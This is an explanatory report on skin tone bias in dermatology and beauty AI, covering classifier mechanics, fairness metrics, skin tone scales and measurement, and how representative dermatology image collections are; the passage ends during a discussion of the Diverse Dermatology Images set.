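# Skin tone bias in dermatology and beauty AI: the evidence, the fixes and the choice of a fairness target

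## How software reads skin, and what counts as a performance gap

Skin tone bias in dermatology and beauty AI is the tendency of software that analyses photographs of skin to work less well for some skin tones, most often darker ones. Skin tone is how light or dark a person's skin is. It is one part of skin colour, which also includes hue (redder or yellower), and it is not the same as race or ethnicity, since people within one ethnic group can differ widely in tone. Doctors, cosmetics companies and the public use such software, most of which diagnoses disease, scores the look of a face or matches make-up.

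A dermatology classifier takes a picture of a skin problem and returns a diagnosis, a ranked list of diagnoses, or a label such as benign or malignant. Someone worried about a mole might use one through a phone app. In one such app, SkinVision, the user holds the rear camera 10 to 20 centimetres from a single spot in good light, and cannot upload older pictures from the phone's gallery (*How to take and upload a photo*). If a classifier labels a melanoma (the skin cancer most likely to kill) as harmless, the patient may miss the chance to have it removed early. If it flags a harmless mole, the patient is frightened and perhaps has a needless biopsy.

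Skin analysis software works from a photograph of the whole face and returns scores for cosmetic features such as pores, wrinkles, spots, and oily or dry areas. A brand's website might use the scores to recommend a cream. A wrong score costs the customer money and may lead them to treat a problem they don't have. The error may also never be noticed, because no biopsy is done to check the score.

A shade matcher estimates skin colour from a selfie and picks the closest foundation. Customers find out quickly if the match is wrong, usually in daylight, when the product looks grey or orange against the neck. Practical Dermatology's *AI and Skin of Color* objects that, for consumer tools in general, outsiders do not know what data the companies used or how they validated the results.

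### From photograph to answer

Most classifiers are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) describes a fairly typical one, built to suggest diagnoses to doctors. A program first crops the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and records each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue, so the network receives about 150,000 numbers. The first layer slides filters, which are small grids of weights, across the picture. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the results. The sum is high where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as a dark edge or a smear of pink. Later layers apply more filters to those sums and so respond to larger patterns, such as a ring or a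 scaly plaque. The last layer gives nine numbers, one for each of eight diseases and one for everything else. A final formula turns these into shares that add up to 100%, and the category with the largest share is the answer.

Nobody writes the filters by hand. Groh and colleagues started from a network that had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and then fine-tuned it, meaning that they continued the training on a smaller, targeted set: 31,219 skin images with known diagnoses. For each image the training program compares the network's shares with the correct label, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and nudges every weight in the direction that shrinks it. The team also rotated, flipped and recoloured the training pictures at random, so that the network would depend less on one kind of lighting. (That helps with bad photographs,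 though in dermatology the colour is also part of the evidence.)

Training of this kind does nothing except lower the average error on the training pictures. Suppose nineteen in every twenty pictures of a rash show it on light skin, where it looks pink. A filter for pink lowers the error on nearly all of them, while a filter for purple would barely change the average. When the network is later given a picture of the rash on dark skin, where it looks purple, its nine shares must still add up to 100%, so it returns an answer anyway, possibly a confident one. The same thing happens with pictures from unfamiliar cameras and clinics. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin imaging (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026), cites an international contest in which the best algorithm's score, averaged over the diseases, was 82.0% on familiar images and 58.8% on a set closer to everyday practice.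 Newer models learn from far larger sets of images (more than two million for one called PanDerm), which should help to the extent that those sets include the cases that were missing before.

Concern about skin tone bias predates most of the software now in use. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an early audit, tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Microsoft, which made one of the three programs, announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the gender feature. *Gender Shades* also noted that nobody could check skin cancer software in the same way without images labelled for skin tone. In August 2018, *Machine Learning and Health Care Disparities in Dermatology*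 (Adamson and Smith) raised the concern about dermatology directly. HealthExec's *Researchers should avoid biases as machine learning grows* summarises its argument as a warning that poor data would yield biased results.

### How skin tone changes the picture

Better training data would not fully solve the problem, because a photograph of dark skin can contain less information about a disease than a photograph of light skin.

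Inflamed skin looks red because extra blood flows through the dermis, the deeper layer. Light has to cross the epidermis above it twice, once going in and once coming out, and the epidermis contains melanin, the brown pigment. If, to use invented figures, the epidermis let through 80% of the light each way in pale skin and 40% in dark skin, then 64% would survive the round trip in pale skin and 16% in dark skin, and the extra blood would have a quarter of the visible effect in dark skin. In a feature carried by UCSF (2021), the photographic scientist Christye Sisson compares this to writing in red pen on dark paper instead of white. Aoki, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Erythema and Skin Tone Variation in Cutaneous Rashes*, add that the inflammation may look violet, grey or brown. They measured the rashes of 44 patients with a handheld colour meter and found higher redness readings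 on darker skin, which suggests that visual inspection misses real inflammation. This evidence is thin, because only one patient had the darkest skin type and the redness readings also rose with melanin on healthy skin, so some of the extra redness may be pigment.

Atopic dermatitis, the most common form of eczema, looks red on lighter skin and purple on darker skin, where, according to Groh and colleagues, it also often involves more dryness, more thickening and patches of lost or added pigment. Doctors grade its severity with scores that count redness, and *Efficacy and Safety of Topical and Systemic Therapies for Atopic Dermatitis*, a review of treatment trials, warns that such scores can make the disease seem milder than it is in darker skin. Software trained on scores that understate severity will learn to understate it too. But darker skin does not make every disease harder to recognise.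 The classic violet colour of lichen planus, an itchy rash, is more common on dark skin than on light.

In Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by ticks, a missed rash can delay treatment. About 80% of patients develop a rash, and antibiotics work best early. The textbook rash is a pink or red bull's-eye, but on darker skin it may be brown, black, purple or off-white. At a clinic in Maryland, Starke, Rebman and colleagues (2023), in *Time to Diagnosis and Treatment of Lyme Disease by Patient Race*, found that Black patients waited a median of 35 days for the right antibiotic, compared with 7 days for White patients. Only 43 of the 1,395 patients were Black. Gould, Willis and colleagues (2025), all employees of the drug company Pfizer, studied a much larger set of insurance claims in *Differences in Lyme Disease Diagnosis among Medicaid and Medicare Beneficiaries*. Among children with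 Lyme disease on Medicaid, the US insurance scheme for people with low incomes, they found that the infection had spread in 28.2% of non-White children and 15.9% of White children. Both studies recorded race rather than skin tone, and access to care surely explains part of the difference. They establish a delay, and the colour of the rash is probably one of several causes.

Those delays come from doctors, but they matter for software because its training pictures come from cases that doctors recognised and photographed. When Groh and colleagues assembled their test images, the dermatologist who chose them could not find enough pictures of Lyme disease on dark skin (or of secondary syphilis on light skin) and had to add some from teaching files.

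For spots and lines, the problem is contrast rather than colour. A mole classifier has to find the mole's edge, and a dark mole on dark skin differs little from its surroundings. SkinVision lists dark spots on dark skin and light spots on light skin as hard to photograph, and offers a manual review by its medical team. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) reports that wrinkles and moles are typically less visible in pictures of very dark faces, so wrinkle scores for those faces could be too low.

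A camera sets one exposure for the whole picture. If that exposure suits a light face, a dark face falls at the bottom of the brightness range, where fine differences disappear. Roth (2009), in *Looking at Shirley, the Ultimate Norm*, traced a bias towards light skin from the chemistry of colour film to the design of digital cameras. Shirley was the woman on the card that photo laboratories used to adjust colour, and Kodak introduced multiracial cards only in the mid-1990s. A flash does not solve the problem, because some of its light reflects off the surface without reaching the melanin, and this shine makes up a larger part of the light the camera receives from dark skin. Ali and Thomsen (2026), in *Photography in dermatology*, advise doctors to use indirect daylight and warn that flash can whitewash darker skin. Practical Dermatology also asks the makers of skin analysis software whether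 their models allow for the possibility that this shine makes darker skin look oilier.

Shade matchers depend on colour more than the others do, and phones record it badly. *Region-Specific Calibration Achieves Excellent Inter-Device Reliability for Smartphone Dermatology* (2025) compared phone and tablet pictures of 965 Korean faces with pictures from a professional camera. It measured the colour difference as delta E, the distance between two colours in a space built to match human vision, and treated anything under 2 as acceptable. The phone averaged 10.6, and no phone or tablet picture came in under 2, although calibration by facial region then brought the devices into close agreement. That sample provides little evidence about dark skin. *True to Tone* (2026) compared the skin of computer-generated people with the photographs they were based on. The median error, measured as an angle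 that describes how light skin is, rose from about 12 degrees in the lightest of six groups to about 49 in the darkest. Another method of sampling colour from the photograph cut the error in the darkest groups by more than 15 degrees, so the camera did not cause all of it. The study did not test make-up matching, but a shade matcher also has to start by estimating skin colour from a photograph.

### Measuring a gap

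A performance gap is the difference between skin tone groups on a chosen measure, and the choice of measure matters a lot. Each measure compares the software's answers with a reference standard, which is whatever the testers accept as the right answer, such as a biopsy result or a dermatologist's opinion. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. The counts below are invented.

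| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| People with melanoma | 100 | 20 |
| Flagged | 90 | 12 |
| Missed | 10 | 8 |
| People without melanoma | 900 | 480 |
| Cleared | 810 | 475 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 5 |
| Sensitivity | 90/100 = 90% | 12/20 = 60% |
| Specificity | 810/900 = 90% | 475/480 = 99% |
| Accuracy (all correct answers) | 900/1,000 = 90% | 487/500 = 97% |

Sensitivity is 30 percentage points lower for people with darker skin, while specificity is 9 points higher and accuracy is 7 points higher. Someone who reported only accuracy would conclude that the software works better on darker skin, even though it misses two in five cancers there. Pooling the groups also hides the problem, because overall sensitivity is 102 out of 120, or 85%.

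The network gives each case a score, and someone chooses the cut-off above which the software raises an alarm. Sensitivity and specificity both depend on that cut-off, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. AUROC is the chance that a random diseased case gets a higher score than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Say three patients with cancer score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three without it score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each patient who has cancer with each who doesn't gives nine pairs. The patient with cancer scores higher in seven of them, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78.

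Two groups can have the same AUROC even when the software misses more ill people in one of them. Suppose that in each group the scores of ill people and of healthy people follow bell curves of equal width, and that every score for darker skin is about one standard deviation lower than it would be for lighter skin. The ranking within each group is unchanged, and the AUROC is about 0.97 in both. But a single cut-off for everyone produces the percentages in the table. A lower cut-off for darker skin would correct this shift, but changing the cut-off can't fix a low AUROC.

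Software that picks one disease out of many needs other measures. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which its leading answer is right, and top-3 accuracy is the share in which the right answer is among its first three. If a classifier lists ringworm, eczema and then Lyme disease for a patient who has Lyme disease, the case counts as correct for top-3 accuracy but not for top-1. A dermatologist might find such a list useful, but a worried parent may well consider only ringworm. Both measures also depend on the number of possible answers. With nine labels, random guessing gets a top-1 accuracy of 11% and a top-3 accuracy of 33%.

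All of these figures are uncertain when groups are small. With only 20 melanomas in the darker group, a 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from roughly 39% to 78%. The figures also depend on who assigned people to the groups. A second person labelling the same photographs might move three of the eight missed melanomas from the darker group to the lighter one. Sensitivity would then be 71% for the darker group and 87% for the lighter, and the gap would fall from 30 points to 17 without any change to the software.

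## How skin tone is measured, and how well the scales work

Researchers must sort people into skin tone groups before they can measure a gap between the groups, and different methods sort the same people differently. They have most often used the Fitzpatrick scale, which the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised in 1975 for phototherapy, the treatment of diseased skin with ultraviolet light. Too high a dose burns the skin, so he wanted to predict which patients would burn.

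### The Fitzpatrick scale

The scale has six types, which describe how skin reacts to the sun. Type I always burns and never tans, type II burns easily and tans poorly, type III tans after a first burn, type IV burns slightly and tans easily, type V rarely burns, and type VI never burns. Fitzpatrick's first version had only types I to IV and covered white patients. The anthropologist Norton, in *Skin pigmentation, race and ethnicity*, dates the two darker types to 1988. Even with them, the scale separates lighter skins more finely than darker ones. (Coarse groups can harm software too: as Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, found, merging Fitzpatrick groups can make the resulting classifiers worse.)

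The Fitzpatrick scale still makes sense for phototherapy. *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* lists two further uses, estimating skin cancer risk and predicting how a patient will tolerate lasers or chemical peels. But the scale has several faults as a record of colour. Shah and colleagues point out that a person keeps the same type for life, while their skin may darken every summer. *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) reports that questions about burning and tanning fit some people badly, including many of Asian, Arab or African American descent. There is also no official set of Fitzpatrick colours to compare with a patient's skin.

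Annotators (the people who label images) often assign Fitzpatrick types to photographs, a practice that spread after *Gender Shades* used the scale in 2018. Arun Vemury, of the US Department of Homeland Security, objects that these labels are not Fitzpatrick types, because a true type comes from the person's own report or a doctor's assessment. An annotator can't tell from a picture how the person's skin burns in the sun, so the number they assign reflects only their impression of skin tone.

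In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard, Vemury and colleagues (2024) tested how well the scales follow real skin colour. More than 1,700 volunteers rated their own skin, and the team then measured it with a colorimeter, a handheld device that lights a small patch of skin and records the colour. Measured colour and a few other factors, such as the volunteer's race, accounted for 30% of the variation in Fitzpatrick answers and 57% of the variation in Monk answers. This difference is roughly what one would expect, because the Fitzpatrick questions are about sunburn, while people using the Monk scale choose from a set of colours.

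### The Monk scale

Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist who studies how skin tone affects how people treat one another, designed his scale to describe skin tone as other people perceive it. It has ten shades, from nearly white to nearly black. Each shade comes as a flat swatch with an exact colour value and as a shaded ball, or orb, which resembles a rounded surface in ordinary light. Annotators are supposed to use the orbs. Monk developed the scale with Google, which released it in 2022. According to Google's *A closer look at the research*, the work began with finding out why the existing tools failed.

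The Monk scale's ten shades are a compromise between detail and ease of use. The older Von Luschan scale has 36 coloured tiles, but Lipnick, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity in research cohorts* that ten of its categories are practically indistinguishable from a neighbour, with a colour difference below 2. Neighbouring Monk shades all differ by at least 2, although the two lightest are only 3 units apart.

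*Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?* (Monk and Eyee, 2024) reports a survey of 2,214 people in the United States. Respondents found the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than the Monk scale or Fenty Beauty's 40 foundation shades, and people with darker skin, people of colour and women felt this most strongly. They rated the Monk scale, which has ten shades, about as inclusive as Fenty's 40. Monk designed the scale himself, and feeling represented by a scale doesn't mean being able to choose the right shade on it. Such preferences can also change with the background colour. When Cook and colleagues asked volunteers to choose between the Monk scale and their own new ten-step scale, every racial group preferred the new one on a grey background, but only Black volunteers did on a white background.

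Cook's team also found that the Monk colours match light skin poorly. They compared each swatch with the average measured colour of the people who chose it. On the white background, only three of the ten swatches came within 15 units of colour difference, whereas the left and right sides of one person's face typically differ by about 3.5. Light skin matches poorly because the palest swatch is much lighter than real skin. Lipnick and colleagues put it at 94 on the CIELAB lightness scale, where 0 is black and 100 is white, while the lightest skin that Cook's team measured was around 70.

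How much this matters depends on what the label is for. Monk offers his shades as illustrations of perceived tone, so a mismatch with a colorimeter is a smaller failing than it would be for a scale meant to measure colour. But an engineer can't use a Monk label to work out how much light a patient's skin reflects. Cook's team also had a rival scale to promote, used the flat swatches instead of the orbs and left the tablet screens uncalibrated. No one has published how the ten colours were chosen, which makes the scale hard to correct.

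### How far annotators agree

Developers usually rely on annotators to judge skin tone from photographs rather than in person. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), by a Google team that included Monk, Schumann and Olanubi, tested how well people can apply the Monk scale to photographs. The team collected 1,515 images, in varied poses and lighting, of 19 people whose skin tones covered the whole scale. Each person's pictures were all taken within four hours, so that tanning would not affect the results. For each person, Monk picked the image that best showed their skin tone and approved a label for it, which served as the reference standard.

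Five professional photographers in India and five in the United States labelled a well-lit picture and a more difficult one of each person. (In a pilot, dermatologists had tended to estimate the tone of skin under the person's clothes, which is sensible in a clinic but didn't suit this task.) The median label from the Indian group was within one step of Monk's for 88.9% of images, and from the American group for 83.4%. That is good agreement, but the margin is generous, since random labels would fall within one step about 28% of the time if the true labels were spread evenly.

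For one subject, the photographers in India mostly chose shades 3 to 5, while those in the United States mostly chose shades 5 to 7. But only three images in the whole experiment showed a significant difference between the two groups. If the team ran one test for each of the 36 or so images that counted, chance alone would produce about two significant differences.

A larger experiment gives better evidence that annotators' location affects their labels. For every image, Schumann and colleagues collected labels from five trained annotators in each of five countries: India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana. Annotators within a country agreed closely, but labels differed systematically between countries. Pooling all 25 labels brought the median within one step of Monk's own label for 18 of the 19 people. The researchers therefore recommend about ten annotators per image, two from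 each of five regions, rather than the usual three. A developer who hires annotators in a single country will get labels that reflect that country's idea of dark skin. Agreement with Monk shows that annotators use the scale as he intends, but not that their labels fit the skin.

Most developers have been far less careful. *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) reviewed 50 computer vision papers and found only nine that described their labelling process, analysed disagreement and reported how many people had each skin tone. Four used racial terms, such as "Asian-skin", as skin tone labels. The researchers then asked 165 annotators in the United States to mark the lightest and darkest tone that each picture could plausibly show, so that they could measure both disagreement between annotators and each annotator's uncertainty.

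Annotators agreed more about photographs of faces than about close-ups of diseased skin. A face gives more context, including clues to race, which the team suspects annotators were using. Whether or not they were, the lower agreement on close-ups is a problem for dermatology, since many of its images show no face. Annotators were also generally more certain when the scale ran from dark to light. Their own skin tone had no significant effect on their labels, but 78% of them were White and few had dark skin, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

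Race affects labels when annotators can see it. In a second experiment, Cook and colleagues showed 1,523 raters photographs of eight people whose skin they had measured. At the same measured lightness, raters placed people who identified as Black about two steps darker than people who identified as White, on both ten-step scales. Raters of every race did this, and their own race shifted their answers by only about a third of a step. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment used only eight faces, and only a few Black and White pairs had similar lightness. Older experiments on how perceived race changes the apparent lightness of a face found an effect in the same direction.

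In the same experiment, one camera made the faces about 22 lightness units darker than another did, but people's ratings moved by well under one step. People allow for bad lighting, unlike a program that averages pixels.

### The individual typology angle

Measuring the skin directly avoids the annotator's opinion. The usual number is the individual typology angle, or ITA, which comes from CIELAB, the colour space with a lightness axis (L*), a green-red axis (a*) and a blue-yellow axis (b*). The formula is:

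ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

The individual typology angle is the angle, in degrees, whose tangent is the skin's lightness minus 50, divided by its yellowness. Lighter skin has a higher angle. The usual categories are very light (above 55), light (41 to 55), intermediate (28 to 41), tan (10 to 28), brown (−30 to 10) and dark (below −30).

Two people can have the same ITA but visibly different skin colours. If one person's skin has an L* of 60 and a b* of 12, and another's has an L* of 65 and a b* of 18, dividing L* − 50 by b* gives 0.83 for both. Both have an ITA of 39.8 degrees and count as intermediate, but the second person's skin is lighter and yellower. If their a* values are equal, the two colours are √(5² + 6²), or 7.8, CIELAB units apart, almost four times the difference that Lipnick's team treated as visible. A foundation that suits one of them could well look wrong on the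 other.

The angle also changes more with lightness in the middle of its range than at the ends. At an L* of 50 and a b* of 15, one more unit of lightness adds 3.8 degrees, but at an L* of 30 and a b* of 8, it adds only about 1 degree. A ten-degree difference between two dark-skinned people therefore reflects a larger difference in lightness than it does between two people with tan skin.

The six skin tone categories based on the individual typology angle (ITA) come from measurements of untanned skin on the backs of mostly light-skinned volunteers, and one category, "dark", covers every angle below −30°. Among the 789 adults in San Francisco studied by Lipnick and colleagues, angles in that category ranged from −30° to −76°, and nearly half of the people in it were below −50°. Lipnick and colleagues propose eight categories, with new boundaries at −10° and −50°. This seems a clear improvement,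 and it requires no new measurements where the original angles were kept.

### What a light-to-dark scale misses

ITA is calculated without a*, so redness does not affect it. The French researchers who invented the angle acknowledged this in 1991 and said that measuring other populations would require a*. Thong and colleagues, who work mainly at Sony, propose adding a second number, the hue angle, which is arctan(b*/a*). It is lower for redder skin and higher for yellower skin. For example, two people who both have an L* of 60 and a b* of 12, but a* values of 8 and 16, have the same ITA of 39.8 degrees. Their hue angles are 56 and 37 degrees.

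Thong's team measured the skin in two widely used collections of face photographs. They counted skin as light above an L* of 60 and as yellow above a hue angle of 55 degrees. In the larger collection, FFHQ, which has 70,000 images, the faces divided like this:

| | Light | Dark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 52.8% | 29.1% | 81.9% |
| Yellow | 13.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| Total | 66.3% | 33.7% | 100% |

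A third of the faces in FFHQ have dark skin, but about six in seven of those are on the red side, and dark, yellowish skin makes up less than 5% of the collection. A scale that runs only from light to dark would miss this imbalance. Two image generators trained on FFHQ reproduced it in 10,000 new faces each. In a separate test, classifiers tended to label people with lighter skin as more feminine and people with redder skin as more smiling, so hue can matter for a model's answers as well as for the make-up of its training data.

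These figures describe colour as it appears in a photograph, where a warm lamp can turn a pink face yellow. Thong's team study apparent colour because that is what a vision model receives, and they say that dermatology and cosmetics have more need of the skin's true colour. Their argument for measuring hue as well as depth applies well to shade matching, where two customers of equal depth may need a pink foundation and a golden one. Its relevance to diagnosis is less certain, since these experiments involved no skin disease. The existing scales capture little of the variation in hue. Cook and colleagues report that the full range of skin hue in their volunteers, about 45 degrees, moved a self-rating on either ten-step scale by little more than one step. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) goes further than Thong's team and treats skin tone as a point in all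 three CIELAB dimensions.

### The scales against the instruments

The 2026 paper by Lipnick's team came from research on pulse oximeters, finger clips that estimate blood oxygen with light and may work less well on dark skin. Regulators want these devices tested on people with dark skin, which requires a rule for whose skin counts as dark. The team applied several such rules to the same participants.

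| Rule for counting someone as dark | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Perceived Fitzpatrick type V or VI | 26% |
| Identifies as Black or African American | 23% |
| One of the three darkest Monk shades | 16% |
| ITA below −30 | 14% |
| ITA below −50 | 7% |

For "perceived Fitzpatrick", staff matched each participant's forehead to a six-colour chart like those found online. Only 51% of the people they placed in types V and VI had an ITA below −30, compared with 77% of those in the three darkest Monk groups. A company using the chart could therefore report that a quarter of its test participants had dark skin when only about half that many would by instrument measurement. Race is no better as a substitute. ITAs ranged from −76 to 39, nearly the whole scale, among participants who identified as Black, and from −32 to 59 among those who identified as White.

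ITA also varies with the part of the body measured. The average was 10 degrees on the forehead and 27 on the inner upper arm, and the share of people with an ITA below −30 was 14% on the forehead and 5% on the arm. An ITA figure is hard to interpret unless the study reports where on the body it was measured.

Weir, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, ran a similar comparison in a New York skin cancer clinic. They recruited 64 patients, spread almost evenly over the six Fitzpatrick types, and took readings at up to 11 places on the body. Repeated colorimeter readings agreed almost perfectly (0.98, where 1 is perfect). Two people using the Monk scale agreed well (0.75, where 0 is chance). The same two agreed much less when they used Pantone's guide, which gave them 138 skin swatches to choose from (0.37 for undertone and 0.45 for depth).

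Weir's team then checked whether people who shared a label also had similar measured skin colour. Monk groups were the tightest and Fitzpatrick groups the loosest on one of two statistics, but all the scales did badly on the other, and neighbouring groups overlapped heavily. Part of the Fitzpatrick result comes from the study design, because each patient had one Fitzpatrick type for the whole body, from forehead to sole, while the raters gave every site its own Monk shade. However, Fitzpatrick still did worst at most sites when the team analysed them separately.

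Instruments can also disagree with one another. In *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026) measured the foreheads of 52 people with two commercial devices, the Delfin SkinColorCatch and the Nix Spectro 2. Each device gave nearly the same result on repeat readings, but the Nix gave an ITA about 36 degrees lower on average than the SkinColorCatch, enough to move someone from "light" to "brown". One participant who reported the lightest Fitzpatrick type got a Nix reading of −32, which is classed as "dark".

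Under draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, at least 12.5% of the participants in an oximeter test should have an ITA below −50. The Delfin put two of these 52 participants (4%) below that threshold and the Nix put nine (17%), so the same group would meet the guideline only with the Nix. Most of the error may come from the Nix. Other researchers have also reported that it reads skin as too dark, and Lipnick's team found that the Delfin agreed closely with a laboratory-grade spectrophotometer. Sooriyaarachchi's team used one unit of each device and had no gold standard, so they could not determine which was right.

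### Matching the measure to the job

For new photographs, the best available method is to take a colorimeter reading beside the lesion or on the face at the same time, and to store L*, a* and b* with the device name and body site. Researchers can then use these three values to calculate ITA, hue angle or any better measure developed later. A reading takes a few seconds. The devices cost roughly $1,500 to $10,000, which a research hospital can afford but many clinics cannot.

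A shade matcher needs all three coordinates, because ITA alone can't separate some people whose skin tones look clearly different to a make-up customer. A classifier test needs groups that are easy to explain and that reveal a gap if there is one, and the Monk scale looks like the best of the simple options. Weir and colleagues ran a melanoma classifier on moles that dermatologists had considered harmless and found that its risk scores differed more between Monk groups than between Fitzpatrick groups. This result is promising but not conclusive, because the two darkest Monk groups held only 27 and 11 images, and small groups differ more by chance.

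Skin tone is harder to measure from old photographs. Weir's team calculated ITA from the pixels of dermoscopy images, which are magnified pictures taken through a lighted lens, and compared the results with colorimeter readings of the same skin. The agreement was between 0.00 and 0.19, which is close to none, so ITA calculated this way is not a sound basis for sorting patients. People judging skin tone from pictures did better. A rater who labelled whole-body photographs on the Monk scale weeks after seeing the patients matched the earlier labels fairly well (0.61 to 0.66), although pictures in white light pushed the labels about 0.7 of a step lighter. Members of the public who assigned Fitzpatrick types to dermoscopy images through a phone app matched the dermatologist's type 56% of the time. Clinics seldom record a patient's skin tone, so most existing image collections have either guessed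 labels like these or no skin tone labels.

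## Counts of who appears in the image collections

Wen, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*, reviewed the 21 freely downloadable collections that included skin cancers. Of the 106,950 images, only 2,236 (2.1%) had a Fitzpatrick type, while about three quarters had the patient's age and sex. Another 200 images had no individual types but came from a group of patients described as all type II or III. Among these 2,436 images, ten showed type V skin and one showed type VI.

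The review could not count images of dark skin in the other 98%, but where the collections came from suggests there were few. Fourteen of the collections named a country, and eleven of those drew only on Europe, North America and Oceania. None of the fourteen came from Africa. In *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets*, Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2024) later searched 54 collections and found skin type labels in three. One of the three, the Brazilian set PAD-UFES-20, has one type VI image among its 1,494 labelled images.

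### The large archives

Three quarters of the images in Wen's review came from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which runs a public archive and regular contests for skin cancer software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* (İsmail Mendi, Kose and colleagues, 2024) lists the sources of the archive's main datasets. HAM10000 holds 10,015 dermoscopy images from a clinic in Queensland and a university hospital in Vienna. BCN20000 holds 19,424 from one hospital in Barcelona. The newest and largest, SLICE-3D, holds about 400,000 pictures of single spots, cropped from whole-body photographs taken at seven clinics in the United States, Australia and Europe. People go to such clinics mainly because they are at risk of skin cancer, and most of them have light skin. *DermAI* (2025) still describes the archive as predominantly light-skinned.

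Measuring skin color from the images may not give an exact figure. *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) cites a comparison of four ways to do this, which found large discrepancies among them. This fits the poor agreement that Weir's team found between pixel measurements and colorimeter readings.

In *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) merged 29 public collections into one set of 1.1 million images, of which only about 3% had a skin type label. They trained a model on the labelled images and used it to estimate the skin types of the rest. They estimated that types V and VI make up 5.8% of the images but 43.8% of dermatology visits worldwide.

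The 5.8% is approximate because it relies partly on skin types estimated by a model. On a score where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.57 at telling the six types apart in images from the merged set and 0.29 on the Brazilian images, which it had not seen in training. It did better with three broad groups (about 0.75), and most of its errors were between neighbouring types. Gröger's team finds it reassuring that the labelled and estimated images have similar distributions of skin types. This is limited support for the estimates, because a model trained mostly on light-skinned examples will tend to reproduce their proportions. Still, the error would have to be very large to explain a gap between 6% and 44%.

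### Fitzpatrick17k

The best-known collection with skin type labels is Fitzpatrick17k, which Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021) described in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*. Its 16,577 images of 114 conditions come from two online teaching atlases, with 12,672 from DermaAmin and 3,905 from Atlas Dermatologico. The atlases gave the condition in each picture but not the skin type, so two to five annotators from the company Scale AI judged the type by eye. They put 7,755 images in types I and II, 6,089 in types III and IV, and 2,168 in types V and VI, and could not decide on 565. There are thus 3.6 times as many images of the two lightest types as of the two darkest.

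A dermatologist also labelled 312 of the images. The annotators matched the dermatologist exactly on about a third of these and came within one type on 78%, compared with about 49% for random labels. Schumann and colleagues cite earlier research in which crowd workers were also typically within one type of a dermatologist. But an error of one type can move an image from the middle group to the dark group, and because the middle group is so much larger, mislabelling a small share of it would put many wrong images in the dark group. If annotators wrongly marked one in twenty of some 6,000 middle images as dark, about 300 of the 2,168 images labelled dark would not belong there.

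The diagnoses are uncertain too, since the pictures came without biopsy results. A dermatologist who checked 504 of them for Groh's team found that 69.0% clearly showed the named condition and 3.4% had the wrong label. The rest were ambiguous or hard to classify.

Many of the images in Fitzpatrick17k are copies of one another. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, used software to find pairs of nearly identical pictures and checked the 1,425 most similar pairs by eye. All but 23 were clear duplicates. In 803 of the 1,425 pairs, the two pictures were labelled with different skin types, and in 199 the types were more than one step apart. Annotators labelled at least one photograph as both type I and type V. Since duplicates show the same skin, these mismatches show that the labels are unreliable. The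 collection also contained X-rays and pictures of plants and poultry.

Abhishek's team deleted the stray pictures and the surplus copies, and where copies had conflicting labels they deleted all of them. Their cleaned version has 11,394 images. Cleaning seems to have removed a larger share of the images of darker skin. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) compares counts before and after cleaning in a subset of 3,230 images for which dermatologists had also described features such as scale or ulcers. Light-skinned images fell from 1,524 to 1,176, a loss of 23%, while dark-skinned images fell from 424 to 242, a loss of 43%. Some of the dark-skinned images in the original count were therefore repeats of the same few patients. Cleaning does not correct the skin type labels of the remaining images, so the study also checked part of its analysis against a second set of labels from the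 company Centaur Labs.

### Collections made in response

Researchers at Stanford built Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), published in 2022, to avoid both problems with Fitzpatrick17k. They searched ten years of pathology reports and selected 656 photographs of lesions with a biopsy result. Dermatologists assigned each patient's skin type from clinic records and photographs. The collection has 208 images of types I and II, 241 of types III and IV, and 207 of types V and VI. *DermDiff* (2025) counts 171 malignant lesions in it, 48 of them on skin of types V and VI.

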